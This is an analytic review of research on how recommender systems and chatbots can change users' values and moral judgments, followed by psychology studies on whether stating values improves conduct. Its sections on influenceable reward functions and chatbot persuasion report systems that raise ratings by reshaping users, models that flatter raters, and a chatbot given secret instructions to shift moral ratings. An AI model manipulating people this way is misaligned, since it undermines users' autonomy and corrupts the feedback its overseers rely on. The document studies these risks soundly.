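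*Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) reports that values diverged across 76 countries between 1981 and 2022, based on World Values Survey data. Values about tolerance and self-expression diverged most, especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world, while countries near each other became more alike. A developer who learned one set of values for everyone in 1981 would now have to adjust it differently for each region.

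### By which values to judge a system that changes them

Suppose a news app can show a reader careful news or angry news. At the start, she rates careful news 10 and angry news 4. After three months of angry news, she rates angry news 12 and still rates careful news 10. The table adds up her monthly ratings over two years.

| Ratings used | Careful feed | Angry feed |
|---|---|---|
| Those she had at the start | 240 | 96 |
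| Those she has in each month | 240 | 264 |
| Those she has at the end | 240 | 288 |

The angry feed scores very badly by her first values and highest by her last. Better data would not determine which values to judge it by, because all three rows describe her ratings correctly.

The middle row also depends on how far ahead the app plans. With the angry feed, she gives a rating of 4 in each of the first three months and 12 in every month after that. Her total after *n* months is 12 + 12(*n* − 3), compared with 10*n* for the careful feed. The careful feed has the higher total until the two tie at twelve months, and the angry feed has the higher total after that. An app that plans only six months ahead therefore gets a higher total by not changing her, while one that plans two years ahead gets a higher total by changing her.

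In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues, including Russell, study this problem in general. They extend the usual mathematical model of decision-making so that a person's reward function can change and the machine's actions can influence that change. In their main example, an app can show Bob conspiracy theories. The first exposure is worth −100 to him, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later exposure is worth 100. An app that maximises the ratings he gives at the time will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead. They also prove that, in a simple class of cases where the person can change only once, a system that plans far enough ahead will always bring about the change if the person would on average give higher ratings after it than before.

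They argue that existing systems come close to making this mistake. A recommender system that maximises clicks over a long period judges each click by the user's tastes at the time of that click. Language model training usually resembles the bottom row of the table, because raters judge an answer after reading it. A model can therefore get a higher rating by changing what the rater thinks before she rates the answer, for example by flattering her, sounding authoritative or leaving out awkward information.

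### Eight ways to choose, and their costs

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which values count. Applied to the news example over two years, they give different answers.

| Values that count | Feed chosen | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Those she has at each moment | Angry | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to please |
| Those she has at the end | Angry | Ignores every objection her earlier self had |
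| Those she had at the start | Careful | Can stop her from ever changing her mind |
| Those she would have developed without the app | Careful, if she would not have changed | Cannot help her become better than she would have been anyway |
| Those she has at each moment, but the app may not alter how they develop | Careful, if it leaves her values alone | Often allows the app to do nothing at all |
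| Those she has now, looking only one step ahead | Careful | Makes the system less capable, and still allows clickbait |
| One set that the designers consider correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to choose the set |
| Every set she could come to hold | Depends on what she would read otherwise | Often leaves inaction as the only option |

Using the reader's first values can stop her from changing, though it seems the safest choice and gives the answer most people would want here. If the app learns her values only after she has come to prefer angry news, it will keep her reading it and try to win her back if she begins to lose interest. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Asking her again each year may not help, because the app has shaped the person who answers.

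A system that follows a person's initial values can also change them into someone who dislikes the result. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a young man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes one. He then dislikes the life, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it is still guided by what he wanted at the start.

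Planning only one step ahead prevents a system from running slow campaigns to change a user, because these require a sacrifice now for a gain later. It does not prevent influence that brings an immediate gain. Clickbait, for example, gets a click today but makes the reader distrust the site next month, and only a system that plans further ahead would take that distrust into account. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer planning partly for this reason. But longer planning makes slow campaigns possible again, so no single planning period removes both problems.

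The rule that one set of a person's values is correct covers proposals such as Yudkowsky's, which is to follow what people would want after reflection. It also covers programs that correct for temptation when they infer what someone likes for lunch. The rule works well if the designers choose the set well, but it leaves them to decide which of the reader's changing ratings should count.

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal is the last rule in the table. A system may act only if the outcome is at least as good as not having the system, by every set of values the person could come to hold. Among the actions that pass, it picks one for which no alternative is better by one set of values without being worse by another. Suppose that without the app the reader would buy a careful newspaper worth 10 a month to her. The angry feed fails, because it is worth only 4 by her first values. If she would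 otherwise read nothing, which is worth 0 to her, both feeds pass. Neither feed is better by both sets of values, so the rule allows either. In Bob's case, only inaction passes.

Finding the right formula isn't enough, because the ratings leave out whatever makes one change acceptable and another objectionable. Suppose the app offered pop songs instead of careful news and opera instead of angry news. A listener rates pop 10 and opera 4, and after three months of opera she rates opera 12. The numbers are the same as in the news example, but many people would say that the app had educated her. Carroll and colleagues likewise note that a different story can change our verdict on their own examples without changing the mathematics.

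Their examples show that each rule can fail, but not how often. They also assume that the system already knows a person's possible values and how each action would change them, which no real system does. This makes the result stronger, because the dilemma remains even with perfect information. They are cautiously optimistic because people manage, without a theory, to help friends whose wishes change.

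### Whether chatbots change moral judgments

The news example works only if a machine can shift what people value. Several experiments have tested whether machines can shift moral judgments, which are narrower than values but easier to measure.

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave two versions of a language model opposite moral outlooks. One was deontological and judged actions by rules, such as never killing an innocent person. The other was utilitarian and judged actions by their effect on total well-being. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two models, assigned at random, and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone again.

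The researchers measured the two inclinations separately. Someone who refuses to kill one person to save five may care a lot about the rule against killing, or may just care little about the five. The method they used, called process dissociation, distinguishes these by including dilemmas in which the harm would not produce a better outcome, so that both outlooks forbid it. In its standard form the calculation is

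utilitarian inclination *U* = P(reject harm | both forbid it) − P(reject harm | they conflict)

deontological inclination *D* = P(reject harm | they conflict) ÷ (1 − *U*)

Someone who rejects harm in 90% of the cases where both outlooks forbid it and in 50% of the cases where the outlooks conflict has *U* = 0.4 and *D* = 0.5 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 0.83.

Each model raised the inclination it had argued for and left the other unchanged. Immediately after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and by 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. The deontological difference had shrunk by about 40%, which is more than the slight decay Lyu and colleagues describe. But the remaining differences were substantial. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random member of the deontological model's group would still have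 had a higher deontological score than a random member of the other group about 65% of the time.

Participants were randomly assigned to models, so the difference between the groups is good evidence that the models caused it. It is weaker evidence that participants' values changed, because they judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, and in the last session some may have remembered the answers they had reached with the model. In a second experiment, the shifts reportedly carried over to people's views on social policies, which memory of the dilemmas would not explain.

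The models in that study argued openly for a position. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested covert persuasion at the University of Hong Kong. Fifty-three people, with an average age of 23, rated how immoral eight acts were from 1 to 9. In one, a manager promotes a relative who performs badly. After four of the ratings, the participant spent five minutes discussing the act with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change the rating. After the other four, the participant talked with a chatbot about something harmless, such as cats and dogs. Participants rated each act again after the conversation, and 47 of them did so once more about two weeks later.

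The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, the direction was random. The table shows average ratings.

| | First | After the chat | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Harmless conversation (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

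The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway. This is regression to the mean. A rating of 8 is more likely than a rating of 5 to contain an error upwards, so the next rating of the same act will on average be lower. The expected second rating is

average of all ratings + *r* × (first rating − average of all ratings)

where *r* is the correlation between two ratings of the same act. Suppose for illustration that the average is 5.5 and *r* is 0.8. A first rating of 7.48 would then fall to about 7.08, and one of 3.19 would rise to about 3.65, without any persuasion. That would account for 0.40 of the 0.67-point fall over two weeks and 0.46 of the 1.48-point rise.

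Teng and colleagues checked for regression to the mean by dividing the acts from the harmless conversations into those rated above 5 and those rated below. These ratings did not change significantly over the five-minute chat, whereas the persuaded ratings did, so the chatbot had a real immediate effect. It is less certain that the effect lasted. Ratings after persuasion for leniency held steady between the second and third ratings, and Teng and colleagues conclude that the persuasion persisted. But over the same period, the high ratings from the harmless conversations fell significantly (p = 0.005), as regression to the mean predicts, so by the third rating both sets may have fallen by the same amount. Ruling this out would require comparing the change from the first rating to the last in both sets, which Teng and colleagues do not report.

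Their overall measure of persuasion has a related flaw. It counts any movement towards the middle as success for the persuasive chatbot, but for the harmless chatbot it averages rises and falls, which partly cancel out. Regression to the mean alone can therefore produce a difference between the two chatbots. The next experiment could avoid the whole problem by randomising the direction of persuasion, regardless of the first rating.

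Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues infer that participants did not notice the attempt to influence them. This is plausible, but a person can like a chatbot and still realise that it is arguing for something. Asking participants what they thought the chatbot was doing would have been a better test. Their views about how severely to punish the person in each scenario did not change consistently, so a chatbot may shift one judgment without shifting others that usually go with it.

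### Whether the reasons do the work

It is less worrying if a chatbot changes people's minds by giving them good reasons than if they would have accepted anything it told them. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested whether the reasons matter in an experiment in May 2023. They asked 1,269 participants whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway tram that will otherwise kill five people. Before answering, participants read advice, with or without an argument, that the researchers attributed to either ChatGPT or an unnamed moral advisor. The table shows how many then thought it right to push the stranger.

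| Advice | In favour of pushing | Against pushing |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, no argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, no argument | 78% | 19% |

The advice made a difference of 43 to 59 percentage points, and adding an argument made no significant difference. Krügel and colleagues suggest that a dilemma is unpleasant and that people welcome any way out of it. People who followed the advice rated identical wording as more plausible when they thought it came from ChatGPT. The experiment had no group without advice, so it cannot show how far each kind of advice moved people from what they would otherwise have said. It also excluded participants who could not correctly recall the advice or its source, and those people may have been less influenced. It did not test whether the effect lasted.

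Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, found that reasons did matter. They adapted Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which people agree with a group that is plainly wrong. Their 165 participants in Russia judged 18 dilemmas. Some answered alone. Some answered on a video call after several other people, all actors, gave the same answer. Others heard a robotic voice, which they believed was an AI system, give an answer with either no justification or one or two sentences of it. On 12 of the dilemmas, the actors and the voice contradicted what most people in that population think.

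On the researchers' index, where lower numbers mean more conformity, participants scored 1.12 with the actors, 1.23 with the voice that gave reasons and 1.56 with the voice that gave none. Reasons gave the supposed machine roughly the influence of a unanimous group. But the index is hard to interpret, because Venerina and colleagues say they derived its reference answers from people who answered alone, yet they count closeness to those answers as conformity. This makes sense only if the reference answers were the opposite of what those people said. The actors never gave reasons, so the study cannot show whether people who explained themselves would have been more persuasive than the machine.

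The two experiments may disagree because they used different kinds of questions. The man on the bridge is a hard case, and someone torn between two answers may accept a recommendation without reasons. Venerina and colleagues' scripted answers went against what people already tended to believe, and people may want a reason before changing their minds. If so, chatbots influence people's judgments most when people are least sure of them, which is also when it is hard to tell whether the advice was good.

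### How often conversations put values at risk

Experiments show what a chatbot can do when someone designs it to persuade. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for similar effects in ordinary use. They had a Claude model classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a conversation disempowering if it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, her value judgments less true to her own values, or her actions less consistent with those values. In their example, someone who cares about a forest is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear it. If a chatbot subtly pressures her into putting economic needs first, her value judgment is distorted, even if she has all the facts right.

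A transcript rarely reveals what someone values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for distortion. In severe cases, a user systematically leaves moral judgments to the AI, for example by writing that she trusts only its ethical guidance. Anthropic, where some of the researchers work, estimates that severe cases occur in about 1 in 2,100 conversations and milder ones in about 1 in 70. If a chatbot held 100 million conversations a day, about 48,000 would be severe. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle had the highest rate of any topic, with roughly 8% showing moderate or severe potential for distortion.

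In most of the moderate and severe cases, users asked Claude for a verdict, such as whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulative. Claude gave one, and they seldom objected. This differs from the covert persuasion in Hong Kong because the user asks for the judgment.

The researchers found no case in the main sample of a user's value judgments becoming visibly distorted. They did find signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that they had acted out of line with their values in 0.018%. But they could detect a distorted value judgment only if the user came to regret it and said so in the same conversation, and someone whose values had changed completely would have no reason to do that. The classifications are also fairly rough. Over 95% were within one level of a human reviewer's, but there were only four levels, so a program that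 always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

Sharma and colleagues do not count a change of mind as distortion if it comes from genuine moral learning, seeing a situation from someone else's side, or correcting a factual mistake. A conversation gets the lowest distortion rating if Claude helps the user clarify her own values and offers several perspectives without imposing a judgment. This distinction is sensible, but the classifier has only the conversation's wording to go on. Suppose a man asks Claude whether he was wrong to read his daughter's diary, is told that he was, and agrees. The transcript could be identical whether he learned something or handed over his judgment.

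The definition also favours the values a person already has. Sharma and colleagues hold that people must discover their values for themselves, and that a machine that substitutes other values may disempower them even if the intent is good. If a chatbot talks a bigot out of his bigotry, he has moved away from the values he held. To call this learning, we have to claim that his new values are better or that they were really his all along, and we can't tell from the conversation whether either claim is true.

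### What makes a change legitimate

People often change each other's values through friendship, education and argument, and usually nobody objects. One difference between a good teacher and a manipulator is that the student knows what the teacher is trying to do. The Hong Kong chatbot fails this test because its instructions told it never to reveal which way it was pushing. But knowing about an influence doesn't always enable people to resist it. Teng and colleagues cite a study in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's attitudes even after a warning about the bias. The test also rules out acceptable influences. A child who grows up among kind people becomes kinder without noticing, and the automatic changes that Bardi and Goodwin describe are a normal part of moving to a new country or joining a new profession.

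It seems better to ask whether the person changed for good reasons. An assistant gives the nurse a reason if it tells her that another colleague can cover the shift, but not if it repeats a slogan. But Krügel and colleagues' participants followed advice equally often when it came without an argument, so someone who is given a reason may not have changed because of it. An argument can also convince people without being sound. Lyu and colleagues' two models used arguments to move people in opposite directions. An experimenter can at least check whether bad arguments work as well as good ones. If they do, people are responding to something other than the quality of the reasoning.

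Later endorsement is the easiest test to apply, because a developer only has to ask users whether they are glad they changed. It is also the easiest to defeat, since the reader who now rates angry news 12 will say that she is glad. In Sharma and colleagues' data, most users who had adopted false beliefs with Claude's support showed no regret. In a separate sample of rated conversations, those with a potential for distortion received more approval than average. Approval was below average where there were signs that a user's value judgments or actions had actually become distorted, but not where the user had come to believe something false. A company that trains its model on approval could therefore reward the influence it wants to avoid.

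A developer could also require the earlier self to agree to the change, as Carroll and colleagues' last rule does. This would protect the news reader, but it would also block many of the changes we are most glad of. A slave owner who became an abolitionist did not want that change beforehand, so a machine that followed this rule could never have helped him make it. But dropping the requirement would make the angry feed acceptable too.

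One way to ease this conflict is to ask people what kinds of influence they accept, not which values they want to end up with. Carroll and colleagues note that they cannot yet express such preferences directly in their mathematics. A reader could agree to spend a month reading the best articles by people she disagrees with, then return to her old feed for a month before anyone asks what she thinks. She would know about the influence, could examine the reasons, and would give her verdict after time away from it. The slave owner might have agreed to hear the abolitionists without agreeing to join them. He might also have refused, and then an AI that followed his choice would have had to leave his values unchanged.

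## Testing whether stating values improves conduct

Teachers and psychologists were asking people to state their values long before machines could learn from the answers. Together, they have tested each step from a stated value to better conduct: stating the value, noticing a conflict, revising a judgment and acting on the revised judgment. Other researchers could not reproduce several of the best-known results.

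### Values clarification in schools

The largest attempt to improve people by having them state their values took place in American schools. *Re-introducing values clarification to the helping professions* (Kirschenbaum, 2013) reports that the educator Louis Raths noticed that apathetic, flighty or over-conforming young people became more purposeful and consistent when someone asked them to reflect on their goals and behaviour. In 1966, Raths and his students Merrill Harmin and Sidney Simon published a method based on this observation in their book *Values and Teaching*.

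They counted something as a value only if it passed seven tests. The person had to choose it freely, from alternatives, and after thinking about the consequences. She also had to be happy with the choice, be willing to affirm it in public, act on it, and do so repeatedly. The teacher's job was to ask questions that prompted students to consider these tests, without judging the answers. If a boy said that he hated pollution, the teacher might ask whether he had considered the other side, whether he would tell the class his view, and what he had done about it. If he had done nothing, he could conclude that he valued clean air less than he had thought, or he could start doing something about pollution.

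The method became very popular. *Methoden der Wertklärung* (Mauermann, 1983) cites a 1974 estimate that hundreds or even thousands of seminars were training American teachers in it.

In 1978 Alan Lockwood reviewed the research on values clarification among school-age pupils and concluded that nobody had shown a systematic effect on their values, self-esteem or personal adjustment. Many of the studies were too poorly designed to show one. Lessons based on the work of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, in which pupils argued about moral dilemmas, did better in the same review, but the gain was in moral reasoning rather than conduct. James Leming's 1981 review was similarly discouraging about values clarification.

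Even a positive result would often have been hard to interpret. Dixon (1978), in *An Investigation into the Use of Raths' Values Clarification Strategies*, assessed eighth-grade pupils with instruments that Raths designed to measure "valuing" as he defined it, and a pupil could do more of this valuing without treating anyone better.

The founders accepted that, writing that they cared less about which values a person arrived at than about how she arrived at them. In their book, a pupil asks whether the class may decide for themselves whether to be honest in tests. The teacher answers that they may decide what to value, but that she will insist on honesty in her tests. *The Values Clarification Movement* objects that the movement refused to distinguish moral from non-moral values while offering itself as a substitute for moral teaching. The teacher's answer supports this objection, since honesty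 in her classroom depends on a rule she imposed, not on values the pupils had clarified.

### Confronting people with their own rankings

Values clarification teachers waited for pupils to notice their own inconsistencies, but the psychologist Milton Rokeach pointed them out. In experiments at Michigan State University in the late 1960s, students ranked 18 values by importance. Rokeach then told them that students there ranked freedom first on average and equality eleventh, which suggested that they cared more about their own freedom than about other people's. He added that supporters of civil rights ranked equality much higher, and invited the students to compare their own rankings with these. The control group only ranked the values.

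More than a year later, students who had gone through this still ranked equality higher than before. Rokeach also measured conduct. Some months after the session, the students received a letter from the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, inviting them to join for a dollar. Those he had confronted were more than twice as likely to join as the control group. They did not know the letter was connected to the experiment, so they had no obvious reason to please him.

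This is among the strongest evidence that making values explicit improves people, because a short session apparently changed what they did months later. But Rokeach told students both that their values conflicted and what the conflict meant. A student could have answered that freedom comes first because nobody can enjoy equality without it, and kept his ranking.

It is also doubtful that the conflict caused the change. In a later variation, the experimenter replaced freedom with happiness and civil rights with labour unions, and students changed no more than a control group. When the experimenter replaced only freedom, students still came to rank equality higher over the next six weeks, although their attitude to civil rights did not improve. This removed the clash between freedom and equality, but students still learned that supporters of civil rights rank equality highly. Those who admired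 the movement may simply have wanted to resemble its supporters.

In 1979 Rokeach, Sandra Ball-Rokeach and Joel Grube tried the technique on the public. They produced a half-hour television programme, *The Great American Values Test*, which the local stations of all three national networks showed at the same time in one area of eastern Washington. The presenters told viewers that Americans ranked freedom third and equality twelfth and asked what this meant. They discussed the value of a beautiful world in a similar way. Residents of Yakima, about 80 miles away, could not see the programme and served as a control group. A few months later, organisations that worked for equality or the environment asked residents of both places for money. The researchers reported in their 1984 book that people who had watched without interruption gave several times as much as those who had not watched.

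People chose whether to watch the half-hour programme about values, though, so those who did may already have been more generous than their neighbours. Comparing the cities avoids this problem, but two cities can differ in many ways besides a television programme. No one appears to have repeated the experiment on that scale. A 1994 review by Grube, Daniel Mayton and Ball-Rokeach found that the shorter laboratory procedure changed people's values more consistently than their behaviour.

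### Preaching a standard and remembering lapses

Rokeach's students heard about other people's inconsistency before they examined their own. In experiments on induced hypocrisy, participants publicly recommend a standard and then recall times they failed to meet it. In theory, the contrast makes them uncomfortable, and behaving better relieves the discomfort.

Jeff Stone, Elliot Aronson and colleagues ran a well-known test of this in 1994 with 72 sexually active students. Some recorded a speech urging teenagers to use condoms and then listed the times they had not used one themselves. Others only made the speech, only listed their lapses, or only read about condom use. Afterwards everyone could buy cheap condoms in private.

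| What the students did | Share who bought condoms |
|---|---|
| Gave the speech and listed lapses | 83% |
| Listed lapses only | 50% |
| Read the information only | 44% |
| Gave the speech only | 33% |

Publicly stating the standard had no effect on its own. Together with the lapses it seemed to have a large effect, but each group had only 18 students, so the gap between 83% and 50% is a difference of six people.

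In *Three Decades of Research on Induced Hypocrisy*, Priolo, Pelt and colleagues (2019) combined 29 published and nine unpublished studies. They found that having people state a value and then recall their lapses improved both their intentions and their behaviour. Too few studies had measured discomfort to show whether it caused the improvement. They also found signs that recalling lapses could work alone, which would make stating the value unnecessary.

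Mauduy, Priolo and colleagues (2024), in *Does the First Step of the Induced-Hypocrisy Paradigm Really Matter?*, compared 16 studies in which the first step made the standard very prominent with 19 in which it did so only weakly. Compared with recalling lapses alone, the full procedure had a moderate effect when the standard was very prominent and little or no effect when it was not. This suggests that stating a value helps if people do it emphatically and then recall their own lapses. The evidence is indirect, because the two sets of studies may differ in other ways, such as the behaviour they tried to change.

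These experiments also deal with the easiest kind of conflict. The participants agree to promote the standard because they already believe in it, and they know what they ought to have done. The experimenter then gives them an immediate chance to do it. The manager deciding how much a friend's recommendation should count faced a harder conflict, because she first had to work out whether her principle or her past practice was wrong.

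### Whether people know their own reasons

To revise a judgment sensibly, people need some idea of why they hold it. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often don't know why they hold a judgment, and make up a plausible reason without realising it. In one of their demonstrations, 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. 12% picked the pair on the far left, and 40% picked the one on the far right. When asked why, the shoppers mentioned qualities such as the knit or the material. None mentioned the position, and when the experimenter suggested it, nearly all denied that it had affected their choice.

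Shoppers may not care much why they chose a pair of stockings, but people do care about their moral views. For *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people walking through a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. About half saw general principles, and the rest saw current controversies in Sweden, such as whether it was right to shelter immigrants whom the government had decided to send home. A paper slip covered some of the statements on the first page. When participants turned the page over, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed statements with the opposite meaning. Someone who had agreed that the government should forbid mass surveillance of email now appeared to have agreed that it should permit it.

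The experimenter then asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which had been reversed. Participants failed to correct more than half of the reversals, even though the researchers counted a reversal as corrected if a participant said only afterwards that something had felt wrong. At least one reversal was accepted by 69% of participants.

Many participants went on to defend a position opposite to their original answer. Three independent raters, who did not know the original answers, read transcripts of the explanations and judged which side each one supported. All three agreed that 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their original answer at least once.

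Weak opinions explain part of this. People with more extreme ratings noticed reversals more often, but even at the ends of the scale, participants failed to correct 31% of the reversed answers. Hall and colleagues left out neutral answers, which a reversal does not change. People who said they had strong moral opinions in general noticed reversals no more often than others. Politically active participants did notice more reversals when the statements were about current controversies, probably because they had argued about those issues before.

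The basic effect, called choice blindness, has appeared in many experiments, though its size varies a lot. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first experiment, in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice while holding the photograph of the other face. They missed 87% of the swaps at the time. In *Depolarizing American voters*, participants corrected 12% of the reversals made to their political answers in one experiment and 41% in another. This may be because the first used a magic trick on paper and the second used a computer, which people expect to malfunction.

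Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found a limit to the effect in Argentina. Participants were less confident in the reversed answers than in their real ones, even when they had not noticed the reversal, so some trace of the original opinion evidently remained. The reversals also did not change how participants intended to vote, although earlier research in Sweden had found such a change.

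These results show that a fluent explanation is poor evidence that a person holds the view she is explaining, though they don't show that people have no moral opinions. This matters for any procedure, such as writing a values card, that summarises a person's values and asks her to approve the summary. She may defend the card well because she believes it records what she said. The third step in the chain is also less reliable, because if people can produce reasons for either side within minutes, someone who notices a conflict can easily find a reason to keep whichever commitment is more convenient.

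### Reminders of values

A person may know what she values and still not think of it when it matters. In 2002, Bas Verplanken and Rob Holland tested whether bringing a value to mind changes what people do. In some of their six studies, participants did a task that drew attention to environmental values and then chose between products. The task led them to give more weight to environmental information and to choose greener products, but only if the environment was already central to how they saw themselves. In another study, people for whom altruistic values were central gave more to charity when the researchers had made them focus on themselves.

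On this account, reminding people of a value helps them act on it only if they already hold it. The finding fits the weak average correlation between the values people report in surveys and their behaviour, since most people are not thinking about their values most of the time. But the studies were small, most measured choices in a laboratory, and no large team appears to have repeated them.

Many attempts to replicate the broader research on priming, in which a word or image influences later behaviour, have failed. *Priming Behavior* (Dai, 2023) nevertheless reports a moderate average effect in a large meta-analysis, even after adjustments for publication bias. That average includes many reminders that have nothing to do with values, so it doesn't show whether any particular reminder works.

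The most famous experiment on moral reminders failed to replicate. In 2008 Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely asked 229 students to write down either as many of the Ten Commandments as they could remember or ten books they had read at school. The students then had four minutes to solve up to 20 grids by finding two numbers in each that add up to 10. Two students, chosen at random, would receive $10 for every grid they reported solving. Half of the students kept their worksheets, so nobody could check their reports, while the other half handed theirs in.

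Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 5,786 students in 25 laboratories, after the original researchers had approved the plan (*Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, 2018). The main analysis covers the 4,674 students at 19 laboratories that met the conditions fixed in advance or had permission to depart from them. The table shows the average number of grids students said they had solved.

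| | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Could cheat, recalled books | 4.22 | 3.35 |
| Could cheat, recalled Commandments | 2.77 | 3.55 |
| Could not cheat, recalled books | 3.06 | 3.24 |
| Could not cheat, recalled Commandments | 3.12 | 3.20 |

In the original study, recalling the Commandments seemed to eliminate cheating. In the replication, students who had recalled them reported solving slightly more grids than students who had recalled books. The average difference, with laboratories weighted by the precision of their results, was 0.11 grids (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.31). This interval excludes an effect as large as the original −1.45. The reminder also did not work better in laboratories with more religious students.

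The replication is less informative about reminders in general, because hardly anyone cheated, so a reminder had little to prevent. Students who recalled books claimed only about 0.15 more grids when they could cheat than when they could not, compared with 1.16 in the original study. The replication still removes the main evidence that a reminder of this kind works, but a fair test would need a situation in which many people are tempted to cheat.

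### Promises to be honest

A tax return is one such situation. Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, tested 21 honesty oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. An oath requires more of people than a reminder does, because they have to commit themselves. Participants earned money in a sorting task, reported their income, and paid 35% of the reported amount as a tax to the Red Cross, so they could keep more by reporting less. The researchers assigned each person at random to one of the oaths or to none.

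The preprint of the study, *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (2024), gives figures for every wording. A selection follows.

| Oath | Share of tax paid | People who under-reported |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 31.3% |
| To earn fellow citizens' trust, will be honest in this study | 82.7% | 28.8% |
| Is an honest person and will be honest in this study | 84.7% | 27.8% |
| Will be honest in this study | 85.0% | 27.5% |
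| Understands that misreporting is forbidden, will be honest in this study | 89.4% | 21.5% |
| Will be honest when reporting final income from the sorting task | 89.7% | 18.5% |

Ten of the 21 oaths increased the share of tax paid by a statistically significant amount. The most effective oath, which named the exact act, raised compliance by an estimated 8.5 percentage points, or 7.4 after correcting for the luck that tends to inflate the best of many results. Compliance was higher when people typed the oath out (92.4%) than when they ticked a box (86.9%).

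Oaths that appealed to people's character, honour, empathy or wish for trust had little or no effect. These oaths come closest to stating a value, while the successful ones resemble an instruction. This fits van den Berg and colleagues' finding that values worded for a particular situation predict behaviour somewhat better than general ones. But none of the 20 special wordings worked significantly better than the plain promise after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, so the ranking of the oaths is less certain than the conclusion that oaths can work. The experts who proposed and selected the oaths failed to predict which would work best.

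The trial had no group that read the same sentence without promising anything, so part of the effect may come from learning or remembering the rule. The average effect across all the oaths was small, at 3.9 percentage points or 0.09 standard deviations. It is also not known how long an oath's effect lasts. Compliance was slightly higher when people took the oath just before reporting their income than when they took it before earning the income, but both happened within one session.

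Earlier research on oaths had produced inconsistent results. Zickfeld and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 124 effects that averaged 0.27 standard deviations, or 0.14 after the strictest correction for publication bias. Field studies of tax evasion, exam cheating and insurance fraud had found mixed effects or none. An influential 2012 paper claimed that people are more honest if they sign a form at the top rather than the bottom. Its researchers failed to replicate the laboratory result in 2020, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021 after other scientists found signs of fabricated data in its field experiment.

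Smaller experiments suggest how oaths affect behavior. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, a truth-telling oath reduced the share of dishonest messages from 56% to 41%. The overall drop was not quite statistically significant by the usual standard, but lies that benefited the sender at the receiver's expense fell by more than half. *Do truth-telling oaths improve honesty in crowd-working?* studied online workers who reported how many heads they got in ten coin tosses. Under oath, fewer claimed all ten, a result that an honest worker would get about once in a thousand attempts. The oath did not mention shirking, and it had almost no effect on how many workers shirked. In *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, oaths reduced dishonesty slightly overall (by 0.13 standard deviations) but increased it in one of the studies.

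### Ethics professors and their students

Experiments last minutes, but people may need years of reflection before their values affect how they live. If so, professors of ethics should behave unusually well. In a study published in 2014, the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed more than 500 professors in five American states. They compared ethicists with other philosophers and with professors in other fields on things like voting, giving to charity, calling their mothers and answering students' emails. They checked some of the answers, for example by sending the professors emails that appeared to come from students.

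The ethicists expressed stricter views on some questions but behaved no better overall. The contrast between views and behavior was greatest for eating meat. About 60% of the ethicists said regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, against 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors in other fields. Yet 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of the other philosophers and 45% of the professors in other fields, and these differences were not statistically significant. In an earlier study of library records, Schwitzgebel found that obscure ethics books, borrowed mainly by specialists, were about 50% more likely to be missing than comparable books in other areas of philosophy.

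Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries in 2019. They too found that ethicists behaved no better on the great majority of questions. Meat was the exception this time, since the ethicists condemned eating it more often and reported eating less of it.

The comparison cannot show what studying ethics does to a person, because people are not assigned to philosophy departments at random. Ethics may attract people who find good conduct difficult and would have behaved worse without studying it. Schwitzgebel has suggested another explanation, that most people aim to be about as good as those around them. On this account, an ethicist concludes that eating meat is wrong, sees that nearly all her colleagues eat it, and decides that she is no worse than average. If he is right, stating one's values does little to change one's conduct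 unless other people's conduct changes too.

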